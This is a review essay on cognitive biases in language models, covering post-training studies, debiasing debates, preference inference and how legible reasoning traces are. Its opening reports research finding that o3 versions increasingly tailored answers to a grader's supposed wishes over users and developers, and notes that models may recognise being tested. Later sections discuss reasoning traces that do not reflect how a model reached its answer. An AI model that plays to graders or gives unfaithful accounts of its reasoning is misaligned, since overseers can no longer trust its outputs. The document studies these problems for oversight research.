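The effect of the grader's supposed wishes grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader rather than users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described conflicting wishes from two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little.

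They implanted the beliefs because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it correctly identified that authority. Still, their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and to versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model receives.

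If models learn this strategy, they adapt to a bias in the ratings much as they adapt to an error in an automatic answer key. A model might even show a human bias when it predicts that a person will rate its answer and avoid that bias when it predicts that a program will check its arithmetic. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether models do this.

### Rewards for correct answers

Training a model with a program that checks its answers can reverse a pattern learned in pretraining. Suppose the program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula above multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that began by giving the popular wrong answer 99% of the time would end up right more than 99% of the time.

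This calculation applies to the questions used in training, and whether the improvement extends to other questions has to be tested. If the reward favours a human mistake here, it was specified wrongly, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how far post-training as a whole moves models away from human behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads a transcript of everything one participant saw and did, and assigns a probability to each of the participant's responses. Its score is the same average penalty of −ln p used in pretraining.

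Post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models almost always predicted people less well than their base models did. Binz and colleagues report the difference as an effect size, the gap in penalties relative to their spread. The average effect was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These losses are modest, since psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. They were largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

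In the Qwen family, the gap between base models and instruction-tuned models has widened:

| Generation | Average effect size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the later training is responsible for the growing gap.

Excessive certainty may be one reason post-trained models predict people's choices less well, but it can't be the only one. If 70% of participants choose option A, a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, and one that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, although A is the top choice of both. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's top choice matched the participant's, and post-trained models did worse on that measure too.

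Further training can make a model more or less human-like, depending on what it rewards. Centaur, a model trained on human responses from an earlier, smaller collection, predicted behaviour in new experiments better than its base model, with an effect size of 0.28. Adding a participant's age, education and other details to the prompt made much less difference, changing the effect size by at most 0.02 in either direction.

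### Games with and without a history

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found that post-training can also improve predictions of what people do. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The main test used 10,050 decisions by people playing bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and simple matrix games over several rounds. For each decision, they recorded the probability a model gave to a choice such as accepting an offer, and calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with what people did.

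The analysis excluded comparisons in which neither model predicted people reasonably well, or in which either model put too little probability on the permitted answers. The base model predicted people better in 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. Stricter or looser cutoffs did not change the overall result, nor did giving both models prompts in the same format.

The post-trained model won 57 of 71 comparisons in games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. The same contrast appeared within the multi-round games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

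Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart suggest that raters reward behaviour they approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, while people who have played several rounds also bluff and retaliate. In a single round, people have no history to react to and stay closer to the theoretical solution. In these one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with this equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. However, one-shot games are also common in textbooks, so post-trained models may simply be better at recalling the standard solution.

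The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training reduced human-likeness in every area, including risky choice, but the two studies measured different things. Psych-201 contains whole sessions, in which a participant's earlier choices help to predict later ones, and it heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The lottery test used separate problems and correlated each model's probabilities with the share of people who chose an option. A model can do well on that test by ranking the problems correctly, even if its probabilities are too extreme.

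### Why tuning can add biases and still make a model less human-like

Some findings appear to contradict Binz and colleagues even more directly. In an earlier study that Itzhak and colleagues cite, instruction tuning made models more biased, and in their own tests it raised all three T5 bias scores they report. Training could both strengthen human biases and make a model less like people, because a bias score measures how much an irrelevant detail changes a model's answers, while Psych-201 measures how well the model predicts what people choose.

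The disease problem shows how these can differ. In it, 72% of people chose the certain option under one wording and 22% under the other. The table shows the probability that each of five imaginary models assigns to the certain option. A lower penalty means a better prediction of people's choices.

| Model | Lives saved | Deaths | Bias score | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 72% | 22% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
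| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reverses the human pattern | 22% | 72% | −0.50 | 1.11 |
| Exaggerates the human pattern | 99% | 1% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Almost always takes the certain option | 99% | 99% | 0 | 2.45 |

If training turned the undecided model into the one that exaggerates, its bias score would rise from 0 to 0.98 and its predictions of people would get worse. Both kinds of study would then be right about the same model. The two T5 and OLMo base models resemble the undecided model in that most of their reported scores were close to zero before tuning.

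Predicting people less accurately does not mean that a model reasons better, either. The last model in the table is consistent and predicts people very badly. The model that reverses the human pattern also predicts them badly, but its answers depend on the wording just as much as people's do. Kraishan found reversed framing effects like this in finished models. The habit of answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues reported is another departure from human behaviour that is not rational. Psych-201 cannot distinguish such changes from improvements in reasoning, because it scores a model's predictions against what participants did, not against correct answers.

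Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture human heuristics and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is plausible for problems that have a correct answer, such as Linda or the bat and ball. It would also fit Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models were mostly rational about beliefs but often human-like in their preferences. But their study did not include the base versions of those models, so it can't show which stage of training produced this difference.

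## Whether to correct, keep or copy human patterns

Developers can make a model more or less like people by choosing what to train it on and what to reward, so they have to decide which human patterns they want. Some researchers want to remove cognitive biases from models. Others would keep the biases that lead to good results, and those who use models to simulate people need the models to reproduce human errors too. Which position suits a pattern often depends on whether the pattern is a mistake or reflects something people value.

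### The case for correcting

The argument for removing a human pattern from a model has three premises:

1. The pattern departs from a norm in a way that harms users.
2. The norm fits the task.
3. Removing the pattern takes away nothing that users want.

Harm is easiest to establish when a model's answer depends on something the user would consider irrelevant. If two patients have the same prognosis and the same wishes, and a model recommends surgery to only one of them because their questions were worded differently, one of them got worse advice. Arkes and colleagues found almost no documented cases of incoherence harming people, but a fault in a model affects far more decisions than the same fault in one person. If the wording of a question leads to the wrong treatment once in 1,000 conversations, a doctor who has 2,000 such conversations harms two patients, while a model that has a million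 harms 1,000.

The normative standard fits the task less often than answer keys imply. Knipper and colleagues marked it wrong to guess that the person in overalls is the electrician rather than the therapist. Training a model not to make that guess would make it less accurate.

The evidence on whether correction removes anything useful is mixed. Horter and colleagues gave less weight to ratings that a bias had probably influenced, and their models did no worse on unrelated tasks. They judged each response separately, because a method that judges only the question also discards the ratings of people who avoided the trap. Instructions are a cruder tool. Huang and colleagues measured how debiasing instructions changed the accuracy of three models on questions about judgment:

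| Bias | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect (selling winning investments too soon and keeping losing ones too long) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

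They suggest that the instructions may interfere with valid heuristics for decisions about time and money, but the models may also have overcorrected. Bini and colleagues found that a four-step procedure for choosing rationally did not reduce bias on three questions about prospect theory, and they suspect that too much information hinders a model. These failures are evidence against using prompts to correct biases, but they don't show that the biases were worth having.

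### The case for keeping what works

The rival position judges each bias by its results. It also has three premises:

1. Some biases lead to good outcomes in the situations where people use the model.
2. A model without biases is not neutral, so removing them is not a safe default.
3. Developers can find out which biases lead to good outcomes.

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that researchers who work on debiasing wrongly assume that biases never help and that a debiased model is neutral. They present keeping the useful biases as one of two options, without fully endorsing it.

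One example meant to show that biases can help is the choice between a treatment with a 10% mortality rate and one with a 90% survival rate. The suggestion, which Gigerenzer also makes, is that a doctor's positive wording may be a useful hint. But if the two treatments are equally good, choosing the one described more positively does the patient no harm and violates no norm. The bias does harm when the treatments differ, for instance when a patient prefers a treatment with 88% survival to one with 10% mortality.

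Recency, the tendency to rely on the latest information and ignore base rates, is a better example. Ignoring base rates causes a large error in the screening problem, but *Psychological AI* presents recency as the basis of the successful one-number flu rule.

To support the claim that no model is neutral, Dentella and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that is about to hit three pedestrians and can turn left to hit only one. A car biased towards inaction stays on course, but neither staying on course nor turning is neutral. Their argument is right about this case but less so about framing. Invariance requires only that advice stay the same however the options are worded, and it favours neither surgery nor radiation. Advocates of correction can therefore accept that no model is neutral and still want a model's advice not to depend on the wording.

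The premise that developers can find out which biases work is the hardest to defend, and Dentella and colleagues concede as much. Judging whether a bias works well requires first deciding which outcome is best, and they add that this decision reflects the interests and experiences of only part of the population. How serious the problem is depends on the task. Hardly anyone disputes that a flu forecast should be close to the number of cases, so researchers can test the recency rule and keep it if it makes forecasts more accurate. But a tendency to advise against reporting a dishonest employer works well for an employee who mainly wants to keep the job and badly for the customers whom the employer is cheating, and no experiment can determine whose outcome should count.

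Dentella and colleagues also observe that the usefulness of a bias can vary with age, culture, language and clinical condition, while developers release the same model almost everywhere. A model can partly adapt by asking users about their circumstances and aims, but it still needs a default for users who don't share them.

### The case for copying

Economists, psychologists and companies use language models to stand in for people, for example to try out a survey or a pension plan. The argument for copying human errors is again based on three premises:

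1. The purpose of the model is to show what people would do.
2. People depart from the norm in the situation of interest.
3. Training or prompting can give the model the same departures.

Psychologists have established that people depart from norms in many situations, but getting a model to do the same is harder. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's decisions in 9,831 choices between gambles. When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would pick the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices, which had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people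 were. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overestimate people's rationality because they learn from books and articles whose editors have removed the mistakes.

In this comparison, the "rational" choice is the one with the higher average payoff. Expected utility theory does not require that choice, so part of the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 may be due to caution rather than error. The distinction doesn't matter for a simulator, because its predictions are wrong either way.

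Newer models have the same tendency. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Emotional prompts changed their choices strongly. Adjusting the models' internal representations to make them decide emotionally had smaller and less reliable effects, but these looked more like the effects of emotion on people.

Models can also depart from the norm in ways that people do not. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that every model in a gambling task distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as likelier than they were and unlikely ones as less likely. GPT and Gemini avoided risk more than people did, while Claude and DeepSeek sought it out. A company that tested a pension plan on simulated savers could therefore get different results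 depending on the model. Training on human data helps models match people, as it did for Centaur, and the results on Psych-201 suggest that a base model is a better starting point than an assistant.

None of this supports building human errors into a model that gives advice. A pension adviser might use a simulator to predict which savers will panic and sell when prices fall. The simulator has to reproduce that mistake to predict it, but a model advising those savers should not recommend it.

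### One behaviour, many goals

To correct a model's mistakes without changing its values, a developer must be able to distinguish the two. Judging whether a bias helps people requires knowing what they want to achieve. A simulator of human behavior doesn't need to separate mistakes from values in familiar situations, but it does in new ones. For example, a clearer leaflet will change people's decision to turn down an insurance policy if they misread the original, but not if they don't want the cover.

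Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal the difference. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases. If π is the behaviour, then

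p(R) = π

An observer sees π and wants to know R. But for every possible R there is some planner that leads to π, if only one that produces π whatever the person values. Suppose a lung cancer patient would choose surgery after reading survival figures and radiation after reading mortality figures. At least five explanations fit:

| What the patient values | How the patient chooses |
|---|---|
| A good balance between early risk and later years of life | Mostly sensibly, but under the influence of the wording |
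| Choosing surgery after survival figures and radiation after mortality figures | Perfectly rationally |
| Choosing radiation after survival figures and surgery after mortality figures | Perfectly anti-rationally, always taking the less valued option |
| Nothing at all | In this way regardless of values |
| A bad balance between early risk and later years of life | Mostly against their own values, but under the influence of the wording |

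The last explanation negates both the planner and the reward function of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats any reward function R as p would treat −R, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

More observation would not show which of the five explanations is right, because they all predict the same choice in every situation. But an assistant that accepted the first would arrange the treatment that best suits the patient, while one that accepted the last would arrange the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, some goal that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half of the greatest loss possible.

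When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The explanation that a person values acting exactly as they do, or values nothing, takes hardly more description than the behaviour itself. The sensible explanation, that biases distort the person's choices, also has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice, for example why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations.

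They prove that the perverse explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex. The conjecture could be wrong if the shortest description of someone's behaviour already works by combining that person's goals with their way of planning, because the sensible explanation would then add almost nothing to the length. Even then, simplicity would not favour the sensible explanation over its mirror image, which is only two minus signs longer.

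Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that resource rationality, which explains many biases as the best use of a limited brain, can solve this problem. They argue that the approach is extremely difficult to carry out and wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem for systems that learn from their users. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with rescaled rewards. For example, someone who rarely opens articles that contradict their views may be avoiding the evidence, or may have found that such articles in their feed are seldom worth reading.

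### Building in assumptions about error

People often agree in their judgments of what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about likely goals and errors that they did not learn from behaviour alone. *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that people attribute preferences to one another to find out what would satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will do. A machine also needs assumptions about likely goals and errors to make the same judgments.

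Researchers usually assume that people err at random, and less often when more is at stake. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model's, with each score replaced by α times the option's value, where α measures how reliably the person chooses. With α at 1, a person picks the better option 52% of the time when the values differ by 0.1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. These errors reveal how strongly someone prefers one option, whereas a person who never erred would pick the better option every time, however small the difference. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that an irrational person whose errors are correctly modelled can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) concludes that when people are still learning, an observer who assumes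 only that they will eventually choose about as well as possible can identify only their favourite action in each situation. An observer who assumes that their errors are random and follow the formula can also estimate their other preferences.

Reward models treat every systematic tendency of human raters as a value. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one, a reward model cannot represent the possibility that they were fooled.

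*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people's mistakes as specific errors instead of random ones. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd). With k at 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the $100. When the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but will switch to the $100 on day 30.

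In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and she stops there instead. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. The researchers gave their program three trips by one person, two of which ended at the doughnut shop and one at the café. A program that assumed only random errors inferred a preference for doughnuts, while theirs put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. They also showed 120 people routes like Alice's and Beth's, after earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These people gave their highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

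Evans and colleagues supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann proved necessary, so this approach doesn't refute the theorem. Their program treats the undiscounted value of a meal as what the person wants and the pull of the nearest shop as the error. Someone who thinks a pleasure now is worth more than the same pleasure later would divide wants from errors differently. The judges' agreement suggests that most people share Evans and colleagues' assumption, at least for choices about doughnuts.

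Language models seem to have absorbed some of these shared assumptions from text. Liu and colleagues showed models which set of objects a person had chosen and asked them to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges, and both sets of inferences were close to what one would infer by assuming the person chose rationally. This does not conflict with the doughnut experiment, because temptation and false belief are unlikely to have much effect on a single choice among objects. But a model that assumes a smoker chooses rationally may conclude that the smoker does not want to quit. Comparing the model with human judges would not reveal this error if the judges made it too.

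### What people accept on reflection

Another way to separate mistakes from values is to ask the people concerned. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) discusses the economist Itzhak Gilboa's definition, under which a person's behaviour is rational if they do not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. Tversky and Kahneman used a similar test for fallacies. Both tests resemble reflective equilibrium, but they apply to one person's choices rather than to a whole system of rules.

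The test works well for framing. When Tversky and Kahneman combined the gambles that most people had chosen separately, everyone rejected the combination, which was $10 worse than the alternative. Similarly, someone might prefer one of two surgeons with the same record only because of how each states it, but few people would defend that choice once they saw both descriptions side by side.

However, the test may show that something is wrong without showing what. If someone's preferences run in a circle, as in the money pump, at least one has to change, but Dietrich and colleagues point out that the inconsistency does not indicate which. Likewise, a patient who chose surgery under one wording and radiation under the other still has to decide between them. A developer can train a model to give the same answer under both wordings, but needs other grounds for choosing that answer.

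### The Allais choices

The best-known hard case for the test comes from the economist Maurice Allais. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives the usual amounts, which are easiest to compare as prizes for 100 numbered tickets:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
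| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. According to the independence axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. In terms of utility, preferring A to B means that

0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0)

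and preferring D to C means the exact opposite. No assignment of utilities can satisfy both.

Allais put two such questions to Leonard Savage over lunch in Paris in 1952, and Savage's answers violated an axiom of his own theory. He later reversed his preference in the second pair and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his original answers. Dietrich and colleagues consider his reasoning sound but deny that it entitles behavioural scientists to identify errors in other people's choices. Savage decided for himself which preference to give up, and he could also have become consistent by switching from A to B. A developer who trains a model to follow the axiom decides for every user which preference to give up.

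Many people do not react as Savage did. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky explained the arguments for and against the axiom to people who had faced such choices, and most continued to violate it. The study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that later experiments to modern standards confirmed the result.

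Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and pointed out any choices that broke those rules. People endorsed the standard axioms 85% of the time, and many then revised their choices to fit. But the alternatives included rules that were the reverse of the axioms, which may have made the axioms look better than they would have on their own.

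Herweg and colleagues left out the reversed rules and used lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms, such as this pair:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but L1 has a 38% chance of paying nothing and L2 has a 42% chance, so L1 is better. In the last column, however, someone who chose L1 gets nothing and knows that L2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might choose L2. About 70% of the violations that the researchers could clearly interpret were intentional, meaning that people stood by them and did not endorse the axiom. Of the roughly half of participants they could classify, 24% never violated an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% intentionally violated at least one. Intentional violations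 significantly outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except the one that favours L1.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and found that people tended to treat it as a mistake to have intransitive preferences or to let an extra option reverse a choice between two others, as Sen's dinner guest appears to do. The result for extra options held up in a new experiment with 451 people. There was no such evidence for violations of independence or of the rule that favours L1.

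Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. This is a serious problem for the test, because someone who stands by a choice may have understood the argument and rejected it, or may not have followed it. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that some of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument, and that people from different cultures judge rationality differently. Reflection is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence of what someone values.

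### Losses and omissions

Loss aversion can be partly a mistake and partly a value. In Kahneman and Tversky's scenarios, where people receive $1,000 or $2,000 in advance, showing them the final totals should remove the part caused by how the choice is described. But someone who has seen the totals may still refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, because a loss would upset their plans or distress them more than a win would please them. That refusal isn't a mistake if they have judged those consequences correctly.

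Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, try to separate people's mistakes from their preferences about risk. Because first answers may contain mistakes, they show participants where their choices conflict with expected utility theory, let them reconsider, and then measure their attitude to risk. A model could do the same for a user who is choosing investments. The reasoning models in *Sparks of Rationality*, which showed little loss aversion by default, might otherwise recommend gambles that the user has good reason to refuse.

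Omission bias is a harder case because some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Under those theories, the self-driving car may be right to stay on course. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an experiment on such dilemmas by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim. GPT-4 gave utilitarian answers, judging actions by their overall consequences, and largely ignored instructions to decide by duties and prohibitions. OpenAI's o3-mini followed those instructions but did not weigh the two approaches against each other when asked to. Of the models tested from other providers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's judgments, while Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo leaned strongly towards utilitarian answers. A developer who corrected omission bias by training a model to minimise total harm would replace a common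 moral view with a disputed theory.

The deer scenarios of Lee and colleagues raise the same difficulty. Someone who cares only about the animal's suffering would be inconsistent if they did nothing in both versions, but someone who believes they have no right to decide its fate could defend that choice. Cheung and colleagues found that models tend to answer "no", and this tendency cannot be defended in the same way because no moral theory makes the form of the question relevant.

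### Where each position works

Correction works best for patterns that people give up once they see them, such as framing effects, the conjunction fallacy and anchoring on a random number. Developers can remove these without agreeing on what makes a life or a treatment good. Correction also suits errors that only models make, such as the tendency to answer "no". Developers should still check that the answer key is right and test whether the correction has damaged other abilities.

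Keeping the human patterns that work is the better policy for forecasting rules, because people agree on the goal and later events show whether a rule achieved it. This policy is much less useful for moral questions, because people can look at the same results and disagree about whether they are good. Copying human patterns is right for simulators of human behavior, if someone has tested them against real people in similar situations.

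That leaves the Allais choices, the part of loss aversion that survives reflection, and omission bias. Always correcting these patterns would override some users' values, and always keeping them would reinforce other users' mistakes. The model can instead explain what each choice implies and ask what matters to the user. For example, it could tell someone choosing between A and B that the gambles differ on only 11 tickets, and that choosing B means giving up a certain million and accepting a 1% chance of getting nothing. The developer still has to choose a default for users who want a direct answer, and should say what it is.

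## Whether human-like reasoning is easier to follow

A human pattern that has no value in itself might still be worth keeping if it makes a model easier to oversee. The argument is that people can follow reasoning that resembles their own, and that if a model's reasoning trace reads like human thought, the model reached its answer much as a person would. An overseer could then understand the model, catch its mistakes and guess where it will make others. If so, post-training has a drawback that accuracy scores don't measure, because Binz and colleagues found that it usually makes models less human-like.

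The trouble is that "follow" can mean several things, and human-like reasoning helps with some of them much more than others.

### Four abilities

Suppose a model answers the breast cancer screening question from earlier. Its trace multiplies the base rate of 1% by the detection rate of 80%, does the same for the false alarms, divides, and arrives at 7.8%. An overseer who "follows" this may have any of four abilities:

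- understanding the text, which means seeing what each sentence says and how it is supposed to support the next
- knowing what caused the answer, which means telling which information and steps the model really used
- checking the answer, which means establishing that 7.8% is right
- predicting failures, which means telling which other questions the model will get wrong

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. The screening problem appears in many textbooks, so the model might have recalled 7.8% and written out the calculation only because textbooks include one. The overseer would understand every line and could check the result with a calculator, but would be wrong about how the model got it. They would probably also expect the model to do just as well with new figures, and it might not. Jev, the specialised model that Imperatrice and colleagues tested, always answered a famous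 conjunction problem correctly but always failed an edited version with the same logic.

A legible trace is enough for the first ability, but the second also requires the trace to be faithful. A trace can have one property without the other. For example, the textbook calculation given with the recalled answer is legible but unfaithful, and a trace in unreadable shorthand might be faithful. Checking the answer requires neither property, since an overseer can redo the sum without looking at the trace.

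### Which traces people find clear

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared the reasoning traces that help models most with the ones people find clearest. They trained four small models to read a passage of facts and answer questions about which events happened at the same time. Each training example paired the right answer with one of four kinds of trace: an original by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a short trace that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Separately, 100 people rated the traces from 1 to 5, 25 for each kind.

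| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 original | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Assembled by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The originals produced the most accurate model in three of four cases, but people found them the hardest to follow. The program's traces were the clearest but helped the models least.

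This is a problem for the claim that people best follow reasoning like their own. DeepSeek-R1's traces sound like someone thinking aloud, full of "hmm" and "wait", while hardly anyone thinks the way the program writes. But people usually remove the false starts and put their reasons in order before sharing their thinking with others. Readers seem to find reasoning easy to follow when it takes the form people use to present it, and a model can imitate that form whatever process it used.

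People rated how well they felt they understood the traces, but nobody tested whether they did. The experiment also used the traces to teach other models, so it doesn't show that a model must write confusing traces to reason well.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Ring-Zero*. They trained a trillion-parameter base model by rewarding correct answers, without any human examples of reasoning. They report that the simple version of this method produces reasoning traces that lack structure and are hard to read. The traces also keep getting longer, even on questions the model already answers correctly, because the training formula gives more weight to longer responses.

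To fix this, they had the model produce several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, and asked the model to cut anything redundant from it. Then they retrained the base model on the results. Its accuracy on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, even though its traces were shorter. The trillion-parameter model also began to number its steps without being rewarded for it, whereas a smaller model had needed a reward.

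On 90 competition problems, a language model acting as judge preferred the final model's traces to those of each of four other models for clarity and logic. Its preferences may not match what people find clear. A smaller Qwen model trained on the final model's traces scored 78.4%, compared with 72.6% for one trained on eight times as many examples from DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 was not in the clarity comparison, so these results don't show that clearer traces make better training data.

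Another approach is to leave the trace alone and change how the overseer sees it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to sort the steps of a DeepSeek-R1 trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the result, and to summarize each one. Readers see the phases as blocks or along a timeline and can click through to the original text. Eighteen people each worked through three traces, one as plain text, one as blocks and one as a timeline.

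People described the model's strategy better with either diagram than with plain text (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1). They also found the work less demanding with the diagrams, although the difference was significant only for the block view. But they were no better at judging whether the answer was correct. Seventeen of the 18 got this right with plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy enough to leave little room for improvement, so the diagrams might still help with harder ones. But the result also fits the distinction between understanding a strategy and checking an answer. Felder and colleagues add that they make no claim about how accurately the trace reflects what happened inside the model.

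### What produced the answer

The second step of the argument, from a human-like trace to a human-like process, is weaker than the first. In 2025 Anthropic examined how one of its Claude models adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. It found two processes running in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

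The explanation is easy to follow, and the schoolbook method it describes gives the right answer, but the model didn't use that method. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but had to find its own way of adding. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a summary of the research, notes that the research methods capture only part of what happens inside a model, so the two processes may not fully account for how the model adds.

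Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found an even less familiar method of addition. For 6 + 8, the model it examined separately works out that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. Enough of these remainders together determine the sum.

In Anthropic's example, the model explained itself after it had answered. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so the model can use what it has written, much as a person uses notes, and may have to if the problem is too long to solve in one go. That makes a trace better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a later explanation, but a reader still has to work out which parts affected the answer.

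Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school mathematics problems and divided the reasoning traces into sentences. To see whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept all the others that came before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the deleted one as an influence. The model always chose its most probable next word, so chance could not explain the difference.

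They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target changed when the influential sentence was missing. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." It depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the sentence that repeats the figures from the problem might seem a more likely influence. Without that remark, the model instead wrote about what it should find first.

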